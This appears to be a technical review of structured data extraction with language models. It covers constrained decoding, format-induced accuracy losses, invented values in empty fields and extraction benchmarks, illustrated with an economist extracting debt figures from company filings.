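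Forcing a valid format usually adds little computation. In *Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs*, Chavan (2026) timed two popular programs on 14 schemas. XGrammar compiled a schema in 4 to 8 milliseconds and slowed generation by less than 4%. Outlines took 2 to 5 seconds on average and up to 19.5 seconds for the most complex schema. It slowed generation by 9% to 13% on four of five models. An economist who uses one schema for 10,000 filings only has to compile it once.

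### Allowed tokens that lead to a wrong value

Masking could in theory make extracted values worse because it checks only whether a valid record is still possible, not whether the model was likely to write one. Suppose the schema's field for the type of a company's main debt allows only "senior notes" and "term loan". A filing describes "a senior secured term loan", so the correct value is "term loan".

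The model begins with `senior` 90% of the time, because it is copying the filing's phrase. Only 1% of those replies continue with "notes", and the rest continue with something the schema doesn't allow. The other 10% of the time, the model begins with `term` and always continues with "loan". Without masking, it writes "senior notes" in 0.9% of replies and "term loan" in 10%, so "term loan" makes up 92% of the valid replies.

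Masking gives almost the opposite result, returning "senior notes" in 90% of records. Both first words are allowed, so the model still begins with `senior` 90% of the time, and "notes" is then the only permitted continuation.

Park, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Grammar-Aligned Decoding*, describe what masking would need to do to preserve the model's own preferences among valid outputs. It would have to weight each token by c(t), the chance that the model would go on to finish a valid output if nothing blocked it:

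correct weight of token t = p(t) × c(t)

In the example, the weights are 0.90 × 0.01 = 0.009 for `senior` and 0.10 × 1 = 0.10 for `term`. Masking treats c(t) as 1 whenever it is above zero. Calculating the true c(t) requires summing the probabilities of every possible continuation, which is impractical for a real model.

Park and colleagues demonstrated the effect by asking Mixtral, an open model, for a string of zeros and ones that ends in 1. Without masking, it succeeded about 90% of the time. When they enforced a grammar that allowed only 00000 or a five-digit string beginning with 1, the success rate fell to 30%. If the model began with 0, it had to produce 00000, which doesn't end in 1. *Future Validity is the Missing Statistic* (2026) proves that the same distortion affects systems that speed up generation by drafting several tokens at once and checking them afterward.

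The simplest exact solution is to generate without masking and discard every invalid output, but this can take many attempts. Park and colleagues built a method that learns from each output which beginnings rarely lead to valid ones. It matches the model's own probabilities more closely, which helps only when those probabilities favor correct outputs. On one programming task, 1,588 of its 2,000 outputs were correct, compared with 12 under ordinary masking. On another, 69 were correct, compared with 363.

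Özgü, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Parser Already Knows*, found a correction that requires less computation. They trained a small program to estimate c(t) from the parser's current position and the candidate token. Their method takes at most 1.25 times as long as ordinary masking. They measured how closely the outputs matched the model's own distribution, but not how many were correct.

In extraction, the distortion should be small if the prompt lists the allowed values, because the model will then rarely start a phrase that the schema blocks. Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026) report supporting evidence in *Constrained Decoding*. They asked four small models to label film reviews "Positive" or "Negative". Allowing only these two words changed accuracy by at most 0.2 percentage points. When they instead allowed only substitutes that the prompt didn't mention, such as "Favorable" and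 "Disappointing", accuracy fell by 6 to 9 points.

### Why masking can't hurt a single attempt

Nguyen and colleagues also prove a more general result. If the prompt and the accepted format stay the same, masking cannot lower the chance of sampling the correct answer. The proof follows from the rescaling. At each step, masking divides the probability of an allowed token by Z, which is at most one. If the correct answer has T tokens and the format allows all of them, then:

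masked chance of the correct answer = unmasked chance / (Z₁ × Z₂ × … × Z_T)

Dividing a probability by a number no greater than one can't make it smaller. In the debt example, masking raises the probability of `150` from 0.60 to 0.86. In the loan example, masking removes nothing on the path to "term loan", so the chance of the correct answer stays at 10%.

This is consistent with the distortion that Park and colleagues found, because the two papers compare masking with different things:

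| Method | "term loan" (correct) | "senior notes" (wrong) | No valid value |
|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt without masking | 10% | 0.9% | 89.1% |
| One attempt with masking | 10% | 90% | 0% |
| Repeated attempts without masking until one is valid | 92% | 8% | 0% |

The proof compares the first two rows and treats an invalid reply like any other error. But the economist can see when a reply has been rejected, whereas "senior notes" enters the regression unnoticed. The proof also doesn't show that masking is better than retrying. In this example, retrying is far more accurate, although it takes about nine attempts per record.

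The proof rests on four assumptions, and an extraction pipeline can break any of them.

The proof treats the model's finished reasoning as fixed and covers only the final answer. Accuracy can still fall if the format shortens the reasoning or leaves no room for it.

**The format allows the correct answer.** The tool maker's passage gives no research expense, so the correct value is `null`. If the economist's schema allows only a whole number in that field, masking prevents the model from writing `null`, and it has to invent a number. Without masking, the model could write `null`, which the validator would reject and the economist could investigate.

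**Most of the apparent gain from masking probably came from removing code fences.** Nguyen and colleagues count a correct answer inside a code fence as wrong because the fence breaks the required format. With masking, their score for Gemma 2 9B on school mathematics problems rose from zero to 86.7%. Galeone and colleagues did about as well with the same model just by using a more forgiving parser.

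Nguyen and colleagues' proof assumes that the model samples its answer. Greedy decoding may not return the correct answer even when that answer as a whole has a higher probability. Most of their experiments used greedy decoding, so the proof doesn't directly cover those experiments.

Masking is also safe with greedy decoding in one case, when the unmasked reply fits the grammar from beginning to end. Each token in that reply was both allowed and the most likely choice, so masking leaves the reply unchanged, apart from the rounding differences that can occur between any two runs. The effect of masking is uncertain when the unmasked reply breaks the format. Unmasked greedy decoding would return "senior secured term loan", which the validator rejects, while masked greedy decoding would return "senior notes" every time. With other documents, the forced token might lead to the correct value, and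 the proof doesn't establish which outcome is more common.

Masked greedy decoding also doesn't get the best results from a model. *GrammarRL* (2026) trained models to work within a grammar and raised their scores under masked greedy decoding by an average of 9.8 points across three tasks and three model sizes.

Nguyen and colleagues found larger gains from restricting the content of an answer than from enforcing its format. In one task, models had to join the last letters of four names and could reason freely before giving the answer in JSON. Enforcing only the JSON format added at most 1.2 points for nine of ten models. Requiring exactly four letters added another 1 to 17 points. For example, one model correctly listed the letters o, y, a and a but answered "oya", and the four-letter rule changed the answer to "oyaa".

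An economist could similarly require a four-digit year. Rules for amounts are riskier. A minimum debt of 1,000,000 would stop the model from returning 150, but it wouldn't make the remaining digits correct. The minimum would also block zero, the correct answer for a company without debt.

### Losses that begin with the prompt

Tam, Wu and colleagues (2024) provide the best-known experimental evidence of harm in *Let Me Speak Freely?*. They tested five models, including GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude 3 Haiku, and found that JSON mode usually lowered scores on tasks that required reasoning. On one task, GPT-3.5 Turbo put the "answer" field before the "reason" field in every JSON-mode reply, so the reasoning came too late to affect the answer. On classification tasks, which are closer to extraction, JSON mode often matched or beat free text.

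Their later results for GPT-4o-mini don't suggest that enforcement was the main problem. The scores below are averages over several versions of each prompt:

| Task | Free text | JSON instructions only | JSON mode | Enforced schema |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | 94.6% | 87.2% | 87.0% | 91.7% |
| Tracking swapped objects | 82.9% | 81.5% | 76.4% | 81.8% |
| Joining last letters | 83.1% | 84.7% | 76.0% | 86.1% |

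The enforced schema did better than instructions alone on all three tasks, though rewording the prompt often moved scores by more than these differences.

Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026), in *The Format Tax*, separated the effect of the prompt from that of masking by running the same prompts with and without masking. They tested six open models on three sets of reasoning problems in four formats, or 72 combinations. Accuracy changed significantly in 39 of them. In 36 of those, the change was already present when the prompt only asked for the format, and in the other three it appeared only with masking. On average, asking for the format lowered accuracy by 3.9 points, and masking lowered it by another 1.6.

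Nguyen and colleagues agree that most of the loss comes from the prompt, but they found that masking usually helped. The difference is probably due to scoring. Lee and colleagues gave credit for correct answers even when the reply broke the format, so their accuracy scores didn't reflect the benefit of making replies readable. In their tests, masking raised the share of valid replies from 56% to 92%, while accuracy fell from 57.3% to 55.7%. A strict parser would have missed many of the correct answers in the unmasked replies.

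Newer commercial models generally lost little or no accuracy when asked for a format, but enforcing XML, which marks fields with tags, lowered GPT-5.4-nano's accuracy on competition mathematics by 59 points. The model wrote much shorter replies, often with a placeholder instead of an answer. Enforcing JSON did not cause a similar drop, and Lee and colleagues suggest that OpenAI had trained the model for enforced JSON only.

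Prompts that ask for JSON are often longer than prompts that ask for prose, so length could explain some of the loss. Fan (2026), in *Capacity, Not Format*, tested this by asking for the same detailed analysis in prose and in JSON, without masking. These are the results on difficult mathematics problems:

| Model | Short prompt, prose | Detailed prompt, prose | Detailed prompt, JSON |
|---|---|---|---|
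| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 89.3% | 89.0% | 88.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 88.7% | 80.7% | 52.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 62.3% | 53.7% | 34.3% |

The two weaker models lost 8 to 9 points with the longer prompt and another 19 to 28 with the JSON format. Much of Haiku's loss occurred because its JSON replies reached the length limit before the answer. GPT-4o-mini lost just as much when Fan quadrupled the limit and no reply was cut off, so the limit can't explain its loss.

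When Fan let the models reason in prose before writing the JSON, Haiku recovered 80% of the lost accuracy and GPT-4o-mini recovered 87%. But GPT-4o-mini scored 10% when it had to submit its answer immediately as the arguments of a software function, compared with 60% in free text.

Extraction usually requires less reasoning than a mathematics problem, and Lee and colleagues expect the losses to be smaller. But some fields need a calculation. If a filing lists debt due within a year separately and the economist wants the total, the model has to add two figures. The schema could put a text field for the working before `long_term_debt`, so that the model writes the two figures before their sum.

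DeepSeek-R1 14B normally reasons at length before answering, and an enforced schema can prevent this. That may also explain why the model produced fewer correct records with an enforced schema in the email tests, even though almost all its replies without one were readable.

### Opposite results from small models

Chavan found that masking helped small models. Five models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters used greedy decoding to generate records, call software functions and extract data from a receipt, a business card and a log. Between 79% and 100% of their replies were schema-valid without masking, and all were with it. Content accuracy under XGrammar rose from 0.77 to 0.99 for Llama 3.2 1B and from 0.87 to 0.94 for Qwen3 0.6B. Qwen3 4B had a perfect score both with and without masking.

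Much of the gain came from fixing data types. Two models read the prices on the receipt correctly but returned text such as `"4.98"` instead of a number, which scored zero. Masking forced them to write numbers, and their score on the task rose to 1. A program that converts text to numbers could have done the same. With only 14 tasks, a single task changes a model's overall score by about 7 points.

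Masking couldn't supply information that the model left out. One task required both a web search and an email. Qwen3 0.6B returned only the search without masking, and masking didn't correct this because the schema accepted a list with one item. Under XGrammar, Llama 3.2 1B included both, but the email contained only the numbers 1 to 5. The economist could have the same problem if the schema requires at least one covenant from every company, because a model that finds none would still have to write something.

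*The Constraint Tax* (Ray, 2026) reports much worse results. Three models with 0.5 to 1.7 billion parameters each attempted 1,000 short problems, such as two-step arithmetic and tracking who holds a key. The enforced schema allowed only the answer.

| | JSON requested in prompt | Enforced schema |
|---|---|---|
| Schema-valid replies | 61.5% | 100.0% |
| Correct answers, including those in invalid replies | 19.7% | 11.0% |
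| Correct answers in valid replies | 12.0% | 11.0% |
| Wrong answers in valid replies | 49.5% | 88.9% |

With a strict parser, enforcing the schema would have lowered accuracy by only one point, but the pipeline would have received many more wrong answers that looked valid. A tolerant parser might have recovered some correct answers from the invalid replies, so enforcing the schema could have lowered accuracy more. The effect also varied by model. SmolLM2, whose replies were often invalid without enforcement, did better with it.

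Ray's most striking result comes from a task much like extraction, in which Qwen2.5-1.5B read 200 meeting requests and returned the date, time, duration, attendee and topic. Enforcing the schema reduced the share of correct records from 91.5% to 48.0%, even though every reply was schema-valid with or without enforcement. In 102 of the 104 records that were wrong under enforcement, the only error was the duration, such as 180 minutes for a 30-minute meeting.

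Masking alone can't explain this if the conditions were otherwise the same. The unmasked replies were already valid, so a mask that allowed all of them would have left greedy decoding unchanged and could not have made sampling less accurate. Something else must have differed. The mask may have been stricter than the validator, since some programs enforce a field order or spacing that JSON Schema doesn't require. The prompts or the serving software may also have differed. Ray found that SmolLM2's accuracy depended on which of two serving programs enforced the schema, and one of them needed a patch before it would run. The result is a good reason to test a particular setup before using it, but it doesn't show that masking in general causes such errors.

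The two studies also used different tasks. Chavan's mostly involved copying or arranging information, while most of Ray's required a calculation with no space for the working. In a smaller test by Ray with four models, accuracy was 26.8% when the schema allowed only an answer and 40.7% when the models reasoned first and formatted the result afterward. The economist's debt field is closer to Chavan's tasks, except where the model has to convert units or add figures.

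### Schemas that providers reject

Companies that host models offer constrained decoding through structured-output modes, in which the user submits a schema with the request. These modes accept only some schemas. When Ferguson and colleagues repeated all 210 of their extraction attempts in such a mode, the share of valid records fell from 51% to 37%.

Most of that fall came from the résumé schema. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all rejected it, so the number of valid résumé records dropped from 26 of 42 to zero. Without the résumés, the share of valid records was almost the same, at 48% with ordinary prompts and 46% in structured mode.

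| Documents | Fields in schema | Fields correct, ordinary prompt | Fields correct, structured mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sports results | 12 | 12.5% | 7.3% |
| Credit agreements | 13 | 56.3% | 54.2% |
| Research papers | 16 | 20.8% | 14.7% |
| Résumés | 31 | 18.4% | 0% |
| SEC filings | 369 | 0% | 0% |

These scores count every field of an invalid record as wrong, so a low score can result from rejected schemas, misread documents or both. The average for research papers hides large changes in both directions. GPT-5.2's score rose from 6% to 51% and GPT-5's from zero to 32%, probably because structured mode prevented many of their empty replies. Claude Sonnet 4.5's score fell from 49% to zero. In structured mode, the two Claude models produced valid records only for sports results.

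Ferguson and colleagues also report that GPT-5's share of correct fields on credit agreements fell from 87% with an ordinary prompt to 70% in structured mode. They suggest that following the grammar may leave the model with less capacity for reading the document. But they tested only ten agreements, so two failed records could cause a fall of this size. They also put the schema in the text of the ordinary prompt but supplied it as a separate setting in structured mode. The comparison shows how well the providers' services worked at the time, but it can't isolate the effect of masking.

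No model produced a valid record for the 369-field schema in either mode. A complete record for one of these filings takes about 24,000 tokens. With an ordinary prompt, a model can skip a section or leave a value empty, but in structured mode it has to write every required field and can reach its output limit before finishing. A record for the economist's four-field schema is far too short to reach that limit. Someone who needs hundreds of fields could split them among several smaller schemas, though Ferguson and colleagues didn't test this.

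### An experiment that would settle the question

None of these studies compares masked and unmasked extraction from long financial documents while holding everything else constant. Such an experiment would need an open model, because a hosted service may change the prompt or the software when a user turns on structured mode. It would use filings with known answers and send exactly the same prompt, including the schema, under four conditions:

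| Condition | What it would measure |
|---|---|
| No masking, strict parser | How often the model breaks the format |
| No masking, tolerant parser and retries | What a good pipeline achieves without masking |
| Masking from the first token | The effect of masking |
| Free reasoning, then a masked record | The benefit of reasoning before formatting |

The mask would have to allow every reply the strict parser accepts, with fields in any order. The length limit would have to be high enough for every record to finish. Researchers would report correct, wrong and missing values separately, because a single accuracy score doesn't show whether values were wrong or missing. The comparison between the second and third conditions matters most to someone choosing a method.

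The experiment wouldn't have to be very large. Suppose masking lowers accuracy by one percentage point, and on 2% of filings one method gets the debt figure right and the other gets it wrong. About 1,600 filings would then give an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level.

The software could also record Z at every step. If Z stays close to one throughout a record, masking changed almost nothing because the model was already following the format. If Z drops to 0.01 in the middle of a value, as it does after `senior` in the loan example, the mask has forced the model away from what it would otherwise have written.

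## How often is a well-formed value wrong?

Once a reply parses and matches the schema, any errors left are in the values. The error rate depends a lot on the documents and on what the analyst asks for. In one recent test, the best models got 83% of values exactly right on short passages but only 24% on long meeting transcripts. In another test, when models were asked about things the documents didn't contain, the best model invented an answer about 1% of the time and a typical one about 25%. More capable systems make fewer mistakes, but on a set of deliberately hard documents from November 2026, the best system still made at least one error in 39 out of 100 documents.

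### Why a model fills an empty field

A model may return 18500000 for the tool maker's research expense even though the passage gives no figure. Sometimes the schema causes this, because constrained decoding blocks `null` in a field that must hold an integer. A retry loop can have the same effect. The model correctly returns `null`, the validator returns an error because the field requires an integer, and the model supplies one on the next attempt. None of the tests described below compares required fields with optional ones, so it is unclear how many invented values start this way. This cause is easy to remove by allowing `null` in every field that a document might lack.

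Training can also reward guessing. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that most tests of language models give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". If the model thinks 18500000 has a 5% chance of being right, guessing earns 0.05 points on average and a blank earns zero. Developers who tune a model to do well on such tests therefore teach it to guess. A penalty for wrong answers would change this. If a wrong answer costs w points, a guess with a chance p of being right is worth making only when

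p − w × (1 − p) > 0, or p > w / (1 + w).

The model should answer only if it is more than 50% sure when the penalty for a wrong answer is one point, and more than 90% sure when the penalty is nine points.

Extraction tests treat blanks a little better, because a blank is sometimes the right answer. LlamaIndex's *ExtractBench* (Zhang, Lyjak and colleagues, 2026) counts a correct `null` as a correct value. (LlamaIndex sells an extraction service. Its test is unrelated to the one of the same name by Ferguson and colleagues.) Even under this rule, a guess has a higher expected score than a blank whenever the guess is more likely to be right than the field is to be empty. If there is a 30% chance that the filing gives no research expense and a 40% chance that 18500000 is correct, guessing 18500000 has the higher expected score, although the guess is wrong 60% of the time. The scale that Tenckhoff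 and colleagues used for their email tests penalized a missing value more than a wrong one, so even a guess that was almost certain to be wrong scored better than a blank.

Kalai and colleagues also prove that a model trained on error-free text would still make errors. Their proof uses any language model as a classifier that labels a statement valid if the model gives it more than a certain probability. The model's error rate is then at least about twice the classifier's, minus two terms that are usually small. When no pattern separates true statements from false ones, as with people's birthdays, both the classifier and the model must often be wrong. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, they expect the model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong before any further training. They asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it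 knew, and it gave three different wrong dates. The argument is theoretical and the examples test recall, so the paper explains why models tend to guess but not how often they do so when the filing is supplied.

A filing also contains many plausible substitutes for the correct value. LlamaIndex's researchers say the characteristic failure on dense forms, such as tax returns, is that models invent values for blank fields. They add that these documents repeat dates, identifiers and amounts in the same format, so a real value can easily end up in the wrong field. In the tool maker's case, a model looking for a research expense might return a marketing expense from the same table.

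### Does the model answer from memory?

A model trained on a company's accounts may repeat a figure from its training data instead of using the one in the document. *Cognitive Load and Information Processing in Financial Markets* (2025) reports a test of this on company filings. For 100 questions, the researchers replaced every correct value in the source with a different one, and the models gave the altered value 99.7% of the time. When the researchers put the original values back as decoys, for example as figures for an earlier period or a single business segment, the models still gave the altered value 99.5% of the time.

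This is good evidence that models rarely override a figure in the text they are given with one from memory, but the researchers supplied the relevant evidence directly, so the models didn't have to find it in a long filing. Every question also had an answer in the text, so the experiment can't show what a model does when the figure is missing, which is when it would be most likely to answer from memory. An economist could test this by deleting the research expense from a famous company's filing and checking whether the pipeline still returns it.

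Memory seems to help models with familiar material. *MemoReason* (2026) builds factual and fictitious versions of a document from one template, with the same structure and questions. Models performed worse on the fictitious versions. If the same is true of filings, testing a pipeline on famous companies will overstate its accuracy on obscure ones, and its errors will be related to company size.

Asking the model where an answer came from doesn't help. In *Context or Knowledge* (2026), four open models read a false statement, such as one naming Tokyo as the capital of France, and answered accordingly. The researchers then removed the statement or replaced it with an irrelevant fact, while keeping the models' stored computation for the question and answer. The models' account of their source never changed, even though they could quote the replacement text.

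### Twenty-one models on a strict test

Singh and colleagues provide the broadest comparison of how often models return a valid format and how often they return correct values. In April 2026 they tested 21 models, from small open ones to GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, on three kinds of source.

| | Wikipedia passages | PDF pages | Meeting transcripts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Records | 5,000 | 209 | 115 |
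| Average length in tokens | 919 | 527 | 7,373 |
| Best value accuracy | 83.0% (GLM-4.7) | 67.2% (Gemma 4 31B) | 23.7% (Gemini 2.5 Flash) |
| Best share of fully correct records | 52.6% | 13.0% | 0.9% or less |

Across the three sources combined, every model produced schema-valid output more than 84% of the time. GPT-5.4 came closest to perfect validity, with 99.97% of its records valid on the Wikipedia passages, but only 48.6% of them were fully correct.

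The researchers first converted every page to text and checked the result, so the middle column doesn't measure how well models read scans. Only 26 of the 209 pages were old scans. The meeting transcripts were also accurate. A pipeline that starts from a poor scan or a recording would probably do worse.

On the other hand, the exact-match rule makes the models look worse than they are. It rejects "First of December" where the key has "December 1st", and an ISBN without the letters "ISBN" in front. Lists must follow the key's order, and any record that fails validation scores zero for all its values. The rule is especially harsh on transcripts, where many fields are short descriptions. In one example, the key has the task "Write baseline for prototype", and a model that wrote "Write a baseline for the prototype" would get no credit.

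A second score in the study gives partial credit for overlapping words. It raises the best transcript result from 23.7% to 46.4%, but GLM-4.7's result on the Wikipedia passages only from 83.0% to 88.4%. Strict matching therefore explains much, but not all, of the poor result on transcripts. Partial credit can also be too generous, since "25 to 35" shares most of its words with the correct "15 to 35 years".

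Singh and colleagues switched off reasoning wherever the provider allowed it, because companies often run extraction that way. For GPT-5, GPT-5 Mini and one DeepSeek model, they could only reduce it. Limiting reasoning probably matters little for copying a name from a paragraph, but it could matter more for identifying which decisions a group reached over several hundred remarks, so the transcript scores may understate what these models can do.

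On the transcripts, enforcing the schema changed value accuracy only slightly, by −0.7 to +3.3 percentage points across the three models tested. GPT-5.4 returned fewer valid records with enforcement than without.

### Questions with no answer in the documents

Singh and colleagues' test measures wrong values of every kind, while *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (Roig, 2026) measures invented ones separately. Roig fills a database with fictional facts and produces documents from it using fixed templates, so the correct answer to every question is known in advance. Some questions have no answer in the documents, so any specific answer to them is invented. These questions are either about people or things that appear nowhere in the documents, or about an optional detail that a particular document leaves out, as with the tool maker's research expense.

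Roig ran 35 open models at four temperatures, eight times in each setup, and processed 172 billion tokens in total. These are the lowest rates of invented answers, with each model at its best temperature:

| Text given to the model | Models tested | Lowest rate | Models below 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32,000 tokens | 35 | 1.19% (GLM 4.5) | 7 |
| 128,000 tokens | 26 | 3.19% (GLM 4.5) | 5 |
| 200,000 tokens | 11 | 10.25% (Qwen3 Next 80B) | 0 |

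The median model invented about 25% of its answers to these questions, even with the shortest text. If 4,000 of the economist's 10,000 filings give no research expense, the table would contain about 48 invented figures at an error rate of 1.19% and 1,000 at a rate of 25%.

The last row exaggerates the effect of length, because four of the five models that stayed below 10% at 128,000 tokens weren't tested at the longest length. Results for individual models are more informative. Qwen3 Next rose only from 7.0% at the shortest length to 10.3% at the longest, while GLM 4.6 rose from 7.0% to 69.5%. A model that does well on short documents can therefore fail badly on long ones, and only testing it on documents of the length it will actually process can reveal this.

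How well a model finds facts is a poor guide to how often it invents them. With the shortest text, GLM 4.5 Air and Llama 3.1 70B correctly answered 91.5% and 90.2% of the questions that had an answer in a single document. On questions without an answer, GLM 4.5 Air invented one 3.4% of the time and Llama 49.5%. The two models would score about the same on a test in which every field has a value, like the email test by Tenckhoff and colleagues.

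Across Roig's 90 combinations of model, text length and hardware, temperature zero gave the best overall accuracy in 60%, and a higher temperature gave the lowest rate of invented answers in 53%. The 53% figure does not support Roig's conclusion that setting the temperature to zero can increase hallucination for most models. Roig compared zero with three higher settings (0.4, 0.7 and 1.0), so if temperature made no difference, one of the higher settings would come out best about 75% of the time by chance. The differences between temperatures were also small. At temperature zero, the same model invented 24.0% of answers on one server and 21.6% on another with identical hardware.

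The evidence is much clearer that runaway replies are more common at temperature zero than at temperature 1. At temperature zero, a model that starts repeating itself may never stop, because the repeated text remains the most likely continuation. Given 128,000 tokens of text, Llama 3.1 8B ran past the output limit in 14.1% of replies at temperature zero and 2.1% at temperature 1. For GLM 4.7 with 200,000 tokens, the rates were 2.6% and 0.05%. In an extraction pipeline, these replies would become missing records, probably mostly from the longest filings.

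Roig tested only open models available in late 2025, and asked questions instead of requesting JSON records. The exact rates may therefore not apply to a newer commercial model filling in a schema.

### The right value in the wrong record

A model can extract a value that appears in the source but record it in the wrong place. Suppose the economist extends the schema to list every loan under the subsidiary that owes it. If the model lists a $40 million loan under the wrong subsidiary, every number in the output is correct and the company's total debt is unchanged, but both subsidiaries' debts are wrong.

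Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026) isolated this error in *Right Values, Wrong Places* by removing the reading step. They gave six open models a flat list of 48 records, such as students with their school and class, and asked for the same records as nested JSON, a task a simple program could do perfectly. Gemma 4 12B kept 97.2% of the values but put only 53.4% of them in the right place.

Of the misplaced values that the researchers could trace, 98.6% had moved together with every other field of their record. If the fields had been misplaced independently, almost no whole records would have moved, but the researchers counted 6,293. Often a record's new location differed from the correct one by a single label, such as Class 2 instead of Class 1. In other cases, the model closed a bracket too early or too late, which put a whole group at the wrong level.

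The researchers then tried a remedy for each kind of error. To stop records from moving to similar places, they sorted the input into the order of the desired output. To stop bracket errors, they replaced the nested structure with separate entries, each labeled with its full address, such as `"North School / Class 1 / Student 7"`. The table shows the number of perfect outputs in 24 new tasks.

| Model | No change | Sorted input | Full addresses | Both |
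|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 9B | 0 | 24 | 0 | 24 |
| Gemma 4 12B | 3 | 8 | 12 | 24 |
| Ministral 3 8B | 0 | 17 | 0 | 24 |

An economist can't sort the facts in a filing before extracting them, but could write a schema that follows the filing's order and avoids deep nesting. A program can then build the nested structure.

Larger models made far fewer of these errors. Qwen3.5 27B and Gemma 4 31B put more than 99.5% of values in the right place on the same structure. On another structure they placed 98% correctly, but only 12 of their 24 outputs were perfect, because a single misplaced record makes an output imperfect.

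Extracting data from real text is harder because the model must also work out which facts belong together. *Diagnosing the Limits of Large Language Models for Structured Scientific Evidence Extraction* (Tan, D'Souza and Auer, 2026) tested five models, including GPT-5.4, on 52 research papers from five fields. Some questions were about the people or things studied, such as the sample size and the country. Others were about reported associations, such as which variable predicted which and how strongly.

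| Task | Samples and places | Reported associations |
|---|---|---|
| One field at a time, F1 | 65.5% | 64.0% |
| Several linked fields, F1 | 42.7% | 42.5% |
| Several linked fields, F1, accepting less detailed answers | 71.3% | 47.2% |
| Final statistic exactly right | 39.0% | 2.3% |

The third row shows that many of the apparent mistakes for samples and places were correct but less detailed than the answer key, such as "children" where the key gives their ages. For associations, accepting such answers made little difference, so most of those errors were real.

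The last row covers questions such as the average sample size or the number of distinct variables across all the papers in a field. For samples and places, the lists behind these answers had an F1 score of 80.3%, but only 39.0% of the final answers were right, because one missing or duplicated item changes a count or an average. Tan and colleagues did not let the models run code. An analyst would normally compute the average with a program, which would avoid some of these errors, but the program would still start from an incomplete list.

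Scores from repeated runs at temperature zero had a standard deviation below three points in most cases. But when MiniMax-M2.5 received all the papers in a field at once, its score for linked facts about samples and places had a standard deviation of 31.8 points over three runs. One person made the answer key and a language model judged most of the matches, so the comparisons between tasks are more reliable than the exact scores.

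### Do better models close the gap?

Singh and colleagues found little improvement from newer or larger models. With the three sources combined, value accuracy was 78.3% for GPT-4.1, 76.9% for GPT-5 and 79.8% for GPT-5.4. Phi-4, an open model with 14 billion parameters, did better than GPT-5 on the Wikipedia passages. These results may reflect the test as much as the models, because with reasoning off and answers scored by exact match, a more capable model has few ways to score higher on a short passage.

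Differences are much larger on longer documents. LlamaIndex's *ExtractBench*, published in July 2026, compares 14 systems on 370 business documents totaling 4,869 pages, using an F1 score based on individual values.

| System | Up to 10 pages | 11 to 50 pages | Over 50 pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| LlamaExtract Agentic Plus | 96.6% | 93.3% | 94.4% |
| Reducto Deep Extract | 94.2% | 80.5% | 92.0% |
| Claude Code with Opus 4.8 | 90.1% | 79.2% | 88.1% |
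| Codex with GPT-5.5 | 95.7% | 91.2% | 78.9% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 87.9% | 69.8% | 27.9% |

Gemini 3.5 Flash had to read the document and write the whole record in one call. On long documents, 83.7% of what it returned was correct (precision), but it found only 26.5% of what it should have returned (recall). It scored 1.5% on tables with more than a thousand rows. Claude Code and Codex are *coding agents*, which can reread parts of a document, write programs and check their own output over many steps. LlamaExtract and Reducto are commercial extraction services. The best of these systems were nearly as accurate on long documents as on short ones, so Gemini's poor results on long documents seem to come from extracting everything in one call.

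LlamaIndex sells LlamaExtract, which came first in LlamaIndex's own test. The researchers made part of the answer key by running several extraction systems and treating the values they all agreed on as candidate answers, so a mistake shared by all the systems could have entered the key. Both facts are reasons to wait for an independent test, though neither shows that the ranking is wrong. The fall in Gemini's score is less open to doubt, because most of it comes from missing rows.

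By late 2026, many systems scored above 95% on most existing tests. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) therefore built a harder one, *ExtractBench Pro*, also from LlamaIndex and published in November. Its 100 artificial documents contain 2,622 pages and more than 144,000 values. Many include rules that change the meaning of their figures, or diagrams and charts that a system has to measure. The researchers tried each document on several systems and made it harder if too many succeeded.

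| System | Documents without an error | Average F1 | Cost per page |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with Opus 5.5 | 61 | 93.1% | 41.2 cents |
| Codex with GPT-6 Astra | 59 | 96.3% | 95.2 cents |
| LlamaExtract Agentic Plus Max Effort | 56 | 92.7% | 36.6 cents |
| Claude Code with Sonnet 5.5 | 34 | 86.8% | 20.0 cents |
| Claude Code with Haiku 5.5 | 12 | 60.2% | 4.7 cents |

More capable models did better. When three Claude models ran in the same software, the smallest got 12 of the 100 documents completely right and the largest got 61. The systems also failed on different documents. For 84 documents, at least one of the top three systems got everything right, and for 91, at least one of all 18 systems did.

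The accuracy takes time and money. Each system had up to three hours per document. With a 30-minute limit, Claude Code with Opus 5.5 would have got 51 documents completely right, and its average F1 score would have dropped to 75.4%. If the economist's 10,000 filings had 100 pages each, processing them with the same system would cost about $412,000 at its average price. A cheaper LlamaExtract setting, which got 38 documents completely right, would cost about $31,000.

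The researchers chose documents that systems had failed on, so the best system's score of 61% doesn't mean that it would make a mistake in 39% of ordinary invoices or annual reports. Some of the systems that helped with the choice were also among those tested. Each system ran only once per document, so the gap between 61% and 59% could easily be chance. When the researchers examined the coding agents' steps, they found that the agents wrote sophisticated programs to combine what they had read, but a common mistake was to misinterpret a rule, such as which items to include in a total.

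### From field errors to faulty records

Even when each field is usually right, many records can contain an error. If each field is right with probability p, and errors in different fields are independent, a record with k fields is entirely right with probability p^k. At 99% accuracy per field, a record with 50 fields is entirely right about 61% of the time (0.99^50).

| Fields in the record | Perfect records at 99% accuracy | Perfect records at 99.9% accuracy |
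|---|---|---|
| 4 | 96% | 99.6% |
| 50 | 61% | 95% |
| 369 | 2.5% | 69% |

The first row shows the economist's four-field schema, and the last shows the large schema for SEC filings from Ferguson and colleagues. How much this matters depends on the use. For a regression on debt alone, only the debt field has to be right, but an auditor certifying a whole record needs every field to be right.

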